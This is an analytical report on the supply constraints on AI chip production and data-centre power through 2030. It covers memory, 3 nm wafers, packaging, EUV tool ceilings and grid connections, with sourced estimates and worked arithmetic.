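Memory makers could in principle convert lines from ordinary memory to HBM, and weak sales of phones and PCs would free some of those lines. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% fall in consumer shipments would release ordinary memory equal, in bits, to nearly 80% of the HBM demanded in 2026. But HBM needs three to four times the wafer area per bit, so the same wafers would produce only 20% to 27% of the HBM demanded that year. Chiam and colleagues expect a smaller fall in shipments, of 10% to 15%, which by the same arithmetic would provide 8% to 16%. Memory makers have probably already planned for a fall of that size.

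Memory makers also have little financial reason to convert production from ordinary memory to HBM. Prices of ordinary memory have risen so much that its margins are close to those on HBM, or higher. Chip designers would probably have to offer more than current contract prices to get extra HBM. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the shortage was expected to last through 2027, and that large customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix.

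### The move to 3 nm

Logic became a tighter constraint in 2026 because most of the main AI chips moved to TSMC's 3 nm process, N3, at about the same time. Google's TPUv7 was already using 3 nm in 2025. Nvidia's Rubin and Amazon's Trainium3 followed, along with many of the processors and network chips in the same servers. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

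The SemiAnalysis figures cover N3 alone and include server processors and network chips, while Epoch's 12% covers 3 nm and 5 nm together and only the AI chips of four designers. Much of the apparent jump therefore comes from measuring different things. The rise from 60% to 86% is more informative because both figures come from the same model. If everyone else gave up N3, AI's use of it could grow by two-thirds from a 60% share, but by only 16% from an 86% share. The 86% is a forecast from March 2026, and it depends on phone makers moving to the newer 2 nm process as planned.

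Phones are the most obvious source of extra 3 nm wafers. Chiam and colleagues estimate that phones will use 437,000 of these wafers in 2026, and calculate that a quarter of them would be enough for about 0.7 million more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more TPUv7s. That is about six Rubins per wafer, far below the 20 in the earlier example, perhaps because each Rubin also needs processors and network chips made on 3 nm. The memory shortage could help free these wafers by raising phone prices and reducing sales. But the extra GPUs would also need HBM, which is scarce too.

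TSMC can't quickly add much 3 nm capacity because it first has to build cleanrooms, the dust-free halls that hold the machines. In the meantime, it is getting more out of its existing factories. In July 2026 its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the company was converting 5 nm tools to 3 nm and sharing capacity between its 7, 5 and 3 nm lines. The finance chief said that TSMC foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion plans, but even if TSMC carries them out, they may fall short of demand.

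Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (September 2026) reported that TSMC's 3nm and 2nm production and its CoWoS packaging were still in short supply. Higher prices are unlikely to reduce AI demand enough to match supply. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes Up to 15% 3nm Price Hike in 2H26* (2026) relays a Taiwanese newspaper report that TSMC is considering raising 3nm prices by up to 15%. If logic is 13% of an AI chip's component cost, a 15% increase adds only about 2% to the total.

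### Has packaging eased?

In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues described TSMC's CoWoS packaging as "tight but easing". They argued that TSMC had no reason to build more packaging capacity than its supply of 3 nm wafers could fill. Chip designers could also use outside companies such as ASE and Amkor, which can do similar packaging, or Intel's competing EMIB technology, which replaces the large interposer with small silicon bridges inside the base.

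Later reports suggest that packaging is hard to get. Wei said in July that CoWoS capacity was still "extremely tight", according to Wang's *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (2026). In October, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* described a possible rise of up to 20%, and Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs* (2026) gave 10% to 20%, citing the *China Times*. Both reports rely on unnamed supply-chain sources, and TSMC had not confirmed the increase. On 15 October its finance chief said only that demand remained strong and that TSMC would ensure enough capacity, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

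Testing has also become slower. Tom's Hardware reports that a Blackwell chip takes three to four times as long to test as a Hopper chip, and that Rubin could take up to seven times as long. At seven times the test time, a factory needs seven times as many test machines for the same output.

New packaging tools are also slow to arrive. Tom's Hardware reports delivery times of up to eight months, compared with three to six before, while Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reports at least seven to nine. A tool ordered in October 2026 would arrive around the middle of 2027. Late tools delay the next expansion but don't affect existing capacity.

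The March assessment and the autumn reports are compatible if "easing" means that packaging was less of a problem than 3 nm wafers. But if 3 nm wafers were the only limit, some packaging lines should have been idle, and there is little sign of that. One reason is that server processors now compete with AI chips for the same lines. According to UDN's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*, the research firm DIGITIMES expects TSMC's CoWoS lines to be full in 2027 and orders for two server processors to spill over to ASE and Amkor. DIGITIMES forecasts 466,000 wafers of CoWoS-like work for those two companies that year, 5.5 times as much as in 2026. TecnoAndroid puts Intel's capacity for the latest version of EMIB at the equivalent of 15,000 to 20,000 wafers a month in 2027. Over the year, Intel's capacity and the work at ASE and Amkor would together equal about 30% of the 2.165 million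 wafers that DIGITIMES expects TSMC's own customers to want.

Packaging capacity therefore looks fully used, but easier to expand than the other two inputs. Customers can use other packaging suppliers, and new packaging tools take months to arrive, whereas making more 3 nm wafers requires new factories.

Published figures for TSMC's CoWoS capacity vary widely, and none of those below come from the company itself.

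| Source | Wafers per month in 2026 | Wafers per month later |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, from analysts' reports | 90,000–110,000 at year-end | |
| Tom's Hardware, October 2026 | over 106,000 | 227,000 in 2027 (target) |
| Asianet Newsable, October 2026 | over 130,000 | 200,000 in 2027 |
| Chen, July 2026 | | at least 200,000 in 2027 |
| TecnoAndroid, September 2026 | 130,000 at year-end | 260,000 at the end of 2028 |

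A reasonable range is 106,000 to 130,000 wafers a month for 2026 and 200,000 to 227,000 for 2027. Part of the disagreement may arise because some estimates are averages and others are year-end values. If capacity rose steadily from about 70,000 at the start of 2026 to 130,000 at the end, it would average 100,000, close to the lower figure. The longer-range figures are harder to reconcile, because going from 227,000 in 2027 to 260,000 at the end of 2028 would mean growth of only 15%, after a year in which capacity had risen by three-quarters or more.

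Forecasts have also been far off. In June 2025 DIGITIMES projected 88,000 wafers a month for the end of 2026. If the current figure of 130,000 is right, that forecast was about a third too low.

More packaging wafers don't necessarily mean more chips, because packages are getting larger. TSMC now mass-produces packages five times the size of a reticle, the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, according to 张's report on the company's October investor call (*台积电法说会*, 2026). A reticle covers about 8.6 cm², so a wafer fits at most 16 such packages, and fewer in practice because rectangles don't fill a circle. TSMC is developing packages of 9 and 14 times the reticle size. At most nine of the 9-reticle packages would fit on a wafer, so TSMC would need almost 80% more wafers to make the same number of packages, although each package would hold more logic and memory.

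## How fast can chip production grow by 2030?

Until about 2028, AI chip production depends mainly on factories that already exist or are nearly finished, because a new one takes between two and five years to build, according to different estimates. Factory owners can give AI designers wafers that phone and PC makers would have used, which takes months, or install machines in cleanrooms that are ready, which takes about a year. Towards 2030, the supply of chipmaking machines may become the limit. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview, Dylan Patel estimated that the EUV lithography tools the world will have by then could make at most 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year, about seven times the likely production of 2026.

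### Taking wafers from phones and PCs

A factory that already makes 3 nm phone chips needs no new building to switch to 3 nm AI chips. The first AI chips would reach customers about four months after the switch at the earliest, because packaging, testing and assembly follow fabrication.

Moving 3 nm wafers from phones to AI chips would add a modest amount of capacity. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a quarter of phones' 3 nm wafers in 2026 would make 0.7 million extra Rubin GPUs. That would take about 109,000 wafers. Moving only 5% would make about 0.1 million GPUs. Patel, who founded the firm where Chiam and colleagues work, estimates that one gigawatt of Rubin capacity takes 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, so the larger transfer would add about 2 gigawatts. He expected the United States alone to add about 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2026. The extra 2 gigawatts would also need about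 340,000 wafers of memory.

It is unclear how many wafers phone makers will give up. Patel said phone sales might fall from 1.1 billion to 800 million in 2026. That 27% decline is about twice what Chiam and colleagues expected for consumer devices. But he expects the deepest cuts in cheap and mid-range phones, and phones with 3 nm chips are mostly expensive. Phone makers' use of 3 nm wafers would therefore fall by a smaller percentage than total phone sales.

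This reserve largely runs out in 2027, when Chiam and colleagues expect AI to take 86% of 3 nm output. Another may become available at 2 nm, the process phone makers are moving to. Patel said in March that 2 nm was suitable only for phone chips so far, but he expects AI chips to follow. AI chip designers could then outbid phone makers for those wafers too.

### Filling cleanrooms and building factories

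Installing machines takes a long time even when the building is ready. ASML, the Dutch company that makes all EUV machines, assembles and tests each one in its own factory, takes it apart, ships it on several planes, then reassembles and retests it at the customer's site. Patel says this takes "many, many months".

TSMC's second factory in Arizona gives a rough check on the figure of a year. 张 reports that the building was finished and machines were being installed by October 2026, and TSMC expects volume production in the third quarter of 2027. The time from installation to volume production would then be 9 to 11 months, plus however long installation had already been under way. This is consistent with a year, though one site is weak evidence.

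Few finished cleanrooms are empty. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues thought the shortage would keep TSMC from fully meeting demand for another two years, and Patel called cleanrooms the main bottleneck for both 2026 and 2027. Chip makers have started looking for space elsewhere. Micron bought a factory in Taiwan from a maker of older kinds of chips. TSMC is discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, a factory planned by Elon Musk's companies, on the condition that TSMC operates it.

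Patel estimates that a completely new factory takes two to three years, or about two for memory. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), gives a range of three to five years. TSMC's latest plan is faster than either. In October 2026 it announced another 3 nm factory in Tainan, Taiwan, with production due in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months later. These figures probably count from different starting points, such as the decision to build, the start of construction or a public announcement. TSMC may have prepared the site well before it announced the factory, and it has built several others in the same city.

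If a factory takes two years to build, companies can still add to 2030 output with decisions made in 2027 and early 2028, but if it takes five, the factories that will be running in 2030 are already under way. A new factory also needs time after it starts production to reach full output.

### Deriving a ceiling from EUV tools

A lithography tool prints one layer of a chip's pattern by shining light through a stencil-like mask onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet light, or EUV. By Patel's count, a 3 nm wafer goes through about 70 rounds of lithography, 20 of which use EUV. An EUV tool costs $300 million to $400 million.

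Patel starts from the wafers needed for one gigawatt of Rubin capacity: about 55,000 at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of memory. The 3 nm wafers alone take

55,000 wafers × 20 passes = 1.1 million EUV passes.

He puts the total at about 2 million passes, including those for the other wafers. If each 5 nm wafer also took 20 passes, each memory wafer would take between four and five.

Patel assumes that a tool processes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time. In a year it makes

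75 × 8,760 hours × 0.9 ≈ 590,000 passes,

so a gigawatt of chips a year takes 2 million ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4 tools, which he rounds to 3.5.

The last input is the number of tools. Patel counted 250 to 300 in factories already and expected ASML to ship 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and about 100 a year by 2030. That adds up to roughly 700 by the end of the decade, and

700 tools ÷ 3.5 tools per gigawatt = 200 gigawatts of new AI chips a year.

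Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he wants to add a gigawatt a week by 2030. That is 52 gigawatts a year, or about a quarter of the ceiling.

### How firm is 200 gigawatts?

The result depends most on the figure of 75 wafers an hour. *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) gives rated speeds of 230 wafers an hour for ASML's current model and 260 for one due in early 2027. If all 700 tools ran at 230, a gigawatt would require only 1.1 tools and the ceiling would rise above 600 gigawatts.

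Output in 2025 suggests that the lower speed is closer to what factories achieve. Epoch AI's highest figure for advanced logic that year was 3.5 million wafers, or 70 million passes at 20 per wafer. At the rated speed, 250 tools could have made about 450 million passes. Memory would have had to account for the other 380 million, which at five passes per wafer would be enough memory for more than 400 gigawatts of Rubin. So the tools must have run far below their rated speed or stood idle much of the time, and probably both to some extent. Older tools are slower, and a layer that needs more light than the rated speed is based on takes longer to print.

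The tools will also get faster, which Patel left out for simplicity. ASML sells upgrades for tools already in factories, which add capacity without a new cleanroom. If every tool became 13% faster, matching the difference between the two latest models, the ceiling would rise to about 226 gigawatts.

Other assumptions make the ceiling too high. AI won't get every tool, as Patel says, because phones, PCs and ordinary servers need advanced chips too. If AI got half, the ceiling would be 100 gigawatts. Tools that arrive during 2030 will also contribute little that year. If we count only the 600 or so in place at the start of the year, the ceiling would be about 170 gigawatts.

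The number of passes per gigawatt will also change, but it is hard to say in which direction. TSMC cut the number of EUV layers considerably between its first and second versions of 3 nm. But memory makers are using EUV for more layers, and each new AI chip tends to carry more memory. Patel expects memory makers to start building cells in three dimensions around the end of the decade, which would yield many more bits from each pass.

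In the interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked whether chip makers could avoid the ceiling by returning to 7 nm chips, which can be made without EUV. Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm chip, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a Blackwell chip performs a little over three times as many. Some of that difference comes from chip design rather than the manufacturing process.

Dylan Patel replied that the practical difference is much larger. Large models run on many chips at once, and data moves far more slowly between chips than inside one. He said Blackwell outperforms Hopper by about 20 times when running the models DeepSeek and Kimi K2.5 at 100 tokens a second. But Hopper and Blackwell come from the same process generation, so the gap mostly reflects design and networking. The comparison is also about running models, whereas training depends more on raw arithmetic. Patel accepted that chip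 makers might go back to 7 nm if compute became valuable enough. The 200 gigawatts are therefore a limit on leading-edge chips. The world could add older ones, but they would cost more and use more electricity for the same compute.

SemiAnalysis sells data on this supply chain and benefits commercially from predicting shortages. But Patel states his inputs, and ASML has since published figures that can be used to check one of them.

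### What ASML and the chip makers plan

ASML (2026) said in July that it could make around 65 standard EUV tools in 2026, planned 30% more for 2027 and was investigating another 30% for 2028. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* puts this at 85 tools in 2027 and 110 in 2028. ASML shipped 44 in 2025.

The table compares this plan with Patel's forecast, starting from 275 tools, the middle of his range. His numbers for 2028 and 2029 are interpolated, and ASML's output is assumed to stay at 110 after 2028.

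| Year | Shipments, Patel | Shipments, ASML's plan | Tools at year-end, ASML's plan | Ceiling if all served AI (GW a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 70 | 65 | 340 | 97 |
| 2027 | 80 | 85 | 425 | 121 |
| 2028 | 87 | 110 | 535 | 153 |
| 2029 | 93 | 110 | 645 | 184 |
| 2030 | 100 | 110 | 755 | 216 |

Patel had argued that ASML's suppliers could not expand quickly. Each tool needs about 18 extremely precise mirrors from the German company Zeiss, and he guessed that fewer than a thousand people there make them. Yet four months later ASML was considering an output for 2028 that he didn't expect even by 2030. In October its chief executive said that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would still fall short of demand and that the company was looking for ways to exceed the 30% in 2028 (RTTNews, *ASML Q3 Profit Surges, Lifts FY26 Outlook*, 2026).

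So far, ASML is increasing output within its existing buildings. The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* reports that the company is shortening tests and converting research cleanroom space to production. Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) adds that the plan needs no new cleanrooms. ASML can make these changes only once, so growth after 2028 may be harder.

Even so, the ceiling for 2030 rises only from about 200 to 216 gigawatts, because most of the tools that will be running then are already in factories or were in Patel's forecast. If ASML managed another 30% in both 2029 and 2030, the ceiling would be about 247 gigawatts.

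TSMC's spending has also risen sharply. Its 2026 budget for factories and equipment is $60 billion to $64 billion, according to Focus Taiwan, compared with a total of roughly $100 billion over the previous three years, by Dwarkesh Patel's round figures. 张 reports that analysts' forecasts for 2027 average $75 billion, with Goldman Sachs at $85 billion and UBS at $90 billion. The company says it has nearly 25 projects under way, and plans 13 factories for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan and five or six abroad. It expects to more than double its 2 nm capacity in 2027, open a factory in Tainan in the first half of that year, in addition to the one due there in 2028, and open a 3 nm factory in Japan in 2028, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看* (2026).

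Wafer output grows more slowly than spending. Epoch AI found that TSMC's capital spending grew 15% a year from 2014 to 2023, while its wafer capacity grew 8% a year. Epoch extrapolated that capacity would grow about 27% a year if spending grew 50% a year. The EUV fleet in the table grows by about 25% a year until 2028, so two quite different methods give similar rates.

Patel expects no significant new memory factories before late 2027 or 2028. Memory makers are ordering equipment for them. Tom's Hardware reports that ASML expects its sales to memory makers to rise by about 75% in 2026.

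AI chip production can grow faster than 25% a year as long as AI takes a growing share of chipmaking tools. If sales in 2026 reach 33 million H100e, at about 830 watts each, those chips will draw about 27 gigawatts before cooling, a little over a quarter of that year's ceiling. Production would then have to grow about 65% a year to reach 200 gigawatts in 2030, or about 40% a year to reach 100 gigawatts with half the tools.

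Computing power would grow faster than gigawatts, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. If that improvement continued at about a third a year, the computing power sold would grow 2.2-fold a year in the first case and 1.85-fold in the second, compared with 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The EUV ceiling would therefore slow growth but not end it. Bengio and colleagues also judged that limits on chip production were unlikely to stop training compute from growing before 2030.

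Such forecasts can go wrong within two years. In 2024 Epoch AI expected leading-edge wafer production to grow 5% to 20% a year and AI die production to grow 30% to 100% a year. It thought there would be enough wafers because in its main projection AI used only about 20% of leading-edge output. It also said that AI might come to dominate the most advanced processes, which is now happening at 3 nm.

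### Why suppliers build less than customers ask

The memory shortage stems from a period of low prices. Memory makers lost money in 2023, and Patel says they built no new factories for three to four years. He and his colleagues began arguing in 2024 that reasoning models, which work through long texts before answering, would need far more memory. He says prices took about a year to reflect this, and memory makers took another three to six months to start building factories.

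Companies further up the supply chain also plan more cautiously. Patel says Nvidia plans for a little less compute than OpenAI and Anthropic know they need, and some companies further up plan for half. He says TSMC prefers to give scarce wafers to ordinary processors because it expects steadier growth there than in AI chips. He thinks most suppliers don't believe in the demand that is coming.

There is a good case that manufacturers are right to be cautious about expanding. A factory approved at the end of 2026 might open at the end of 2028, and if it takes five years to pay for itself, its owner needs demand to last until the end of 2033. AI companies can't promise that. Patel recounts that Anthropic held back from buying more compute because it feared bankruptcy if its revenue grew more slowly than expected. He says suppliers turned OpenAI away for about four months in 2025 because they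 doubted it could pay. By his reconstruction, Google raised its request for TPU capacity several times over within six weeks that year and had to explain to TSMC why. If the companies closest to the demand misjudge it this badly, manufacturers further up the supply chain have reason to discount their forecasts.

Shortages are also profitable for companies that already own factories. Patel says the price of ordinary memory has tripled, and each new factory would push it back down. A memory maker can therefore believe its customers' forecasts and still prefer to expand slowly.

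The 3.5 EUV tools needed to make a gigawatt of chips cost about $1.2 billion, while the gigawatt itself costs roughly $50 billion to build. AI companies and cloud providers would lose far more from missing tools than ASML would from a few unsold ones, so it makes sense for them to take over some of the risk, and they have begun to do so. Patel says Nvidia got so much of TSMC's 3 nm capacity partly because it placed early orders that it could not cancel, and that it was negotiating three-year contracts with memory makers. ASML's chief executive said in October that chip makers were speeding up their expansion because their own customers were signing more long-term commitments.

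## How much electricity can AI data centres get, and how soon?

The AI chips likely to be sold in 2026 will draw about 27 gigawatts, and Patel adds 20% to 30% for cooling and for power lost on the way to the servers. The United States alone has about 1,300 gigawatts of generating capacity, so for now it is harder to get a gigawatt to one site by the time the chips arrive than to find enough power stations. In November 2026 the largest operating AI site could supply about 1 gigawatt to its computers. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a study by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI, projects that the largest training run could need 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030.

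### Energy, capacity and power at one site

A steady draw of one gigawatt uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that data centres of all kinds used 485 TWh in 2025 and projects about 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of world demand. In its November 2026 outlook, the agency projects 1,000 TWh for 2030, with AI sites causing about 75% of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Data centres' electricity use rose 17% in 2025, while world electricity demand rose 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

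Annual energy use matters for fuel and emissions, but the number of chips that can run at once depends on power capacity, measured in gigawatts. TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030* gives the IEA's figures as about 120 gigawatts in late 2026, with another 120 expected by 2030. The 485 TWh that data centres used in 2025 averages only 55 gigawatts over the year. This is lower than capacity partly because the two figures are from different years, and partly because operators keep reserves, fill new halls gradually and run many ordinary servers well below their maximum.

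The IEA also tracks 93 purpose-built AI data centres by satellite. Their capacity grew from under 2 gigawatts to about 17 in the two years to September 2026, and should reach about 50 when they are complete. Most AI chips are probably outside these sites. The roughly 60 sites in a similar Epoch AI database accounted for about 27% of the world's AI compute in July (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*).

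The most important figure for a training run is the power available at a single site. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, first at about 1,037 megawatts, followed by SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

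These figures cover the computers but not their cooling, and Epoch expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The order of the top two is therefore uncertain. With Epoch's default allowances for cooling and other overhead, New Carlisle would need about 1,240 megawatts in total and Colossus 2 about 1,320. Colossus 2 also has more computing power, with 1.1 million H100e compared with New Carlisle's 818,000, according to Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution*. If all of Colossus 2 trained one model for 100 days at 35% utilisation, the run would use 3.3e27 FLOP, more than six times the estimate for Grok 4.

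A large data centre can wait years for a grid connection even in a country with plenty of generating capacity. US data centres used 176 TWh in 2023, which EPRI gives as 4.4% of national consumption. The country's average draw was therefore about 460 gigawatts, roughly a third of its generating capacity. Some of the unused capacity is solar and wind, which isn't available on demand, and some is reserve for hot afternoons. Even so, another gigawatt of demand would raise the average by only 0.2%.

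A 1-gigawatt data centre can need a large share of the local power supply. The first phase of xAI's original Colossus site drew 150 megawatts, or 5% of the Memphis utility's peak demand, so a 1-gigawatt site there would equal a third of it. Utilities sized each area's lines and substations for the demand they expected, and power from a distant station can't reach a new site if the lines in between are full. A developer can finish a data centre years before the transmission line that would supply it. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. TechRadar reports that renewable power projects take one to five years and that transmission lines can take three to five times as long.

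### What the largest training run may need

EPRI and Epoch derived the range of 4 to 16 gigawatts from three growth rates:

growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in duration).

A training run needs less power for the same compute if its chips are more efficient or it lasts longer. In the past, compute grew about fourfold a year, chip efficiency 1.4-fold and run duration 1.26-fold, so power grew about 2.3-fold a year.

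EPRI assumes that until 2030 compute keeps growing 4.2-fold a year, with a range of 3.6 to 4.9, and that efficiency improves by 33% to 52% a year. The lower efficiency figure is the average of two estimates of past progress. The higher one adds a doubling, spread over five years, from training with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers. EPRI also assumes that training runs lengthen by only 10% to 20% a year, because leading runs already last about 100 days and developers don't want competitors to release a better model first. A Monte Carlo simulation over these ranges shows power growing 2.6-fold a year, with 80% of results between 2.2 and 2.9.

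Starting from about 100 megawatts in early 2025, that leads to 1 to 2 gigawatts in 2028 and 4 to 16 in 2030. EPRI's range corresponds to about four and three-quarter years of growth, over which the central rate gives

0.1 GW × 2.6^4.75 ≈ 9 GW.

The projection exceeds the historical trend mainly because EPRI assumes that training runs will lengthen more slowly while compute keeps growing as fast as before. The study acknowledges that developers might accept slower growth in compute instead. It also leaves out limits on supply, and says it is unclear whether a 10-gigawatt run will be feasible by 2030, even across several sites. A 16-gigawatt run would draw most of the roughly 20 gigawatts that all US data centres used on average in 2023.

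So far, sites have grown faster than the projected need. In the central projection, the largest run would need about 0.5 gigawatts in late 2026, and Colossus 2 and New Carlisle each have about twice that. Fairwater Wisconsin, at about 2.7 gigawatts including overhead, would exceed the projected range of need for 2028. Sites may fall short after that, since none of the largest sites Epoch ranks will reach 4 gigawatts. But a developer could start a site in 2028 and open it in 2030, or spread one run across several grids.

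Backers of the Stratos project in Utah want to build up to 9 gigawatts on one site, starting with 1.5. At full size, it would use more electricity than the rest of the state. Kiplinger reports that protests and lawsuits have delayed the start of work.

### What delays a connection

A developer who wants grid power files a request with the utility or grid operator, which studies whether the network could carry the extra load when the grid is under the most strain. If it couldn't, the project has to wait for new lines or substations. Each project affects the study results for the others, so a long queue slows everyone in it, including developers whose projects are ready.

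Many requests for grid power will never become data centres. In June 2026 the chairman of Texas's utility commission said that "a lot of that load will not actually come here". In August the queue at the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, held more than 1,800 projects asking for 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centres. The grid's record peak demand, set on 22 July, was 91 gigawatts (Casper, 2026, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*). When ERCOT sorted the large requests in September, it conditionally put 66 gigawatts in its top tier and 128 in a second tier, and excluded 302 from its first group study (National Law Review, *Texas Large Loads*).

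Regulators are trying to discourage speculative requests. A draft Texas rule would let a project that withdraws recover only 20% of its remaining financial security, although the commission may soften the rule. Commission staff have also proposed a standard contract that would require the customer to pay the full cost of its connection facilities.

Shortages of power equipment cause further delay. A large site needs transformers to lower high-voltage power to a level its equipment can use. Asianet Newsable reports that the IEA expects the power equipment shortages to last for years and has lowered its outlook for data centres partly because of them.

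Turbines are the scarce part of gas power stations. Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens and Mitsubishi, make the large turbines for combined-cycle plants, which also generate electricity from the turbines' exhaust heat. Dwarkesh Patel cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that the three could together make about 60 gigawatts of turbines a year for all customers. According to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, the IEA counted plans for about 180 gigawatts of gas plants linked to US data centres in August 2026. Those plants would take the three companies' entire output for three years. Dylan Patel says Google has already paid deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029.

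Developers also need permits and some local tolerance. A Gallup poll from March 2026, cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026), found that 71% of US adults opposed building AI data centres in their area. After the November elections, nine states had a governor or governor-elect who had promised or imposed a pause, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026). Those states have 41% of the data-centre capacity planned in the United States.

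### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026 Texas governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a grid connection. ERCOT stopped its first group study the same day and also stopped letting data centres of 75 megawatts or more switch on. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) estimated that about 300 large data centres could face delays. Developers had to disclose their owners, subsidies, power and water use, and plans to limit noise and other effects on neighbours.

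The order gave regulators leverage they had lacked. An earlier survey of 377 data-centre companies got only 28 replies (Jacobs, *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*). By early November, with their connections at stake, 93% of 465 projects had replied to ERCOT (La Nación, *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*).

The grid pause exempted projects that generated all their own power and those in parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid. But on 21 September, Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres. Gas generators need air-pollution permits, so the order could hold up developers who had avoided the grid pause by planning their own gas plants.

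The environmental pause ended on 16 November. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that a permit for a $24 billion SpaceX data centre followed within days. National Law Review found no sign as of 28 November that ERCOT had lifted the grid pause, although some news stories took the end of the environmental pause to mean that the whole freeze was over. ERCOT's findings are due on 10 December, and the utility commission will discuss them on 17 December, four and a half months after the order. Abbott lost re-election on 3 November. His successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium from when she takes office in January until legislators pass stricter rules.

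The pauses have had no clear effect on construction so far. Using satellite images, Cleanview counted 8.4 gigawatts of data centres started across the United States from July to September, 28% less than in the previous quarter. In October developers started 4.6 gigawatts, nearly double the amount a year earlier. That included a 450-megawatt building in Abilene, started while both Texas pauses were in force. Most of the pauses that governors have promised will affect projects that haven't started, and data centres opening today result from decisions made about two years ago. If Texas loses capacity because of a pause, most of the loss will appear in 2028.

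### Ways round the queue

Developers increasingly generate their own power on site. Patel expects about half of the capacity added towards the end of the decade to work this way, even though on-site generation almost always costs more than a grid connection.

A combined-cycle gas plant is the cheapest and most efficient option, at about $1,500 per kilowatt, but the wait for turbines appears to be two to three years, judging by Google's deposits. Developers who can't wait use less efficient machines: smaller industrial turbines, truck and ship engines, or turbines adapted from aircraft engines. Patel counts 16 manufacturers of gas-powered generating equipment and says the alternatives can cost up to $3,500 per kilowatt. xAI used gas generators at Colossus while it waited for more grid power.

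Patel says that PJM, the largest US grid operator, plans for about 20% spare capacity and assumes that turbines run at 90% of their rating. With those margins and 25% for cooling and losses, a gigawatt of computers needs about 1.7 gigawatts of generators, which would cost $2.5 billion at the low price and $5.8 billion at the high one. The $3.3 billion difference adds about 7% to the roughly $50 billion cost of building a gigawatt of AI capacity. Patel puts the rent on that capacity at $10 billion to $13 billion a year, so the expensive generators are worth buying if they let the site open three to four months sooner. They also burn more gas, but electricity is a small part of the cost of compute.

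Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it. Patel says they cost somewhat more than combined-cycle plants, but that Bloom Energy, which makes them, can expand production quickly.

Solar panels with batteries need no fuel or turbines, and the IEA gives a range of one to five years for renewable projects. But if panels average a quarter of their rated output, supplying a steady gigawatt takes at least 4 gigawatts of panels, plus enough batteries to last the night and more for cloudy days. Wind needs even more spare capacity, since Patel would count on only about 15% of a wind farm's maximum output. He includes solar with batteries among the options that could each supply tens of gigawatts, and expects their cost to keep falling.

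A data centre can also agree to use less grid power at peak times. Grid operators must be able to meet demand on the hottest day of the year, so some of their lines and power stations are idle most of the time. The peaks last a few hours on a few days a year. Patel estimates that if batteries or backup plants covered them, data centres could use about 20% of the US grid's capacity, or 200 gigawatts. Such an agreement needs little new transmission, so how soon data centres get the power depends mostly on regulators, and Patel concedes that the rules would be hard to arrange.

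Cutting load costs little if it happens rarely. A site that shut down for 100 hours a year would lose about 1.1% of its computing time, worth $110 million to $150 million at Patel's rents. A training run would also restart slowly after each shutdown, as Reflection's did. A site with its own batteries or generators could keep training through the peak.

### Why training makes power draw swing

Training usually splits each batch of data across thousands of chips, which process their parts, exchange results, and start the next batch together. The chips draw close to full power while calculating and less while waiting for the exchange. This cycle repeats every few seconds or faster, and because the chips work in step, the whole site's power draw rises and falls with it. All the chips may also wait at once when one fails or the system saves a copy of the model. Serving users draws power more steadily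 because thousands of unrelated requests average out.

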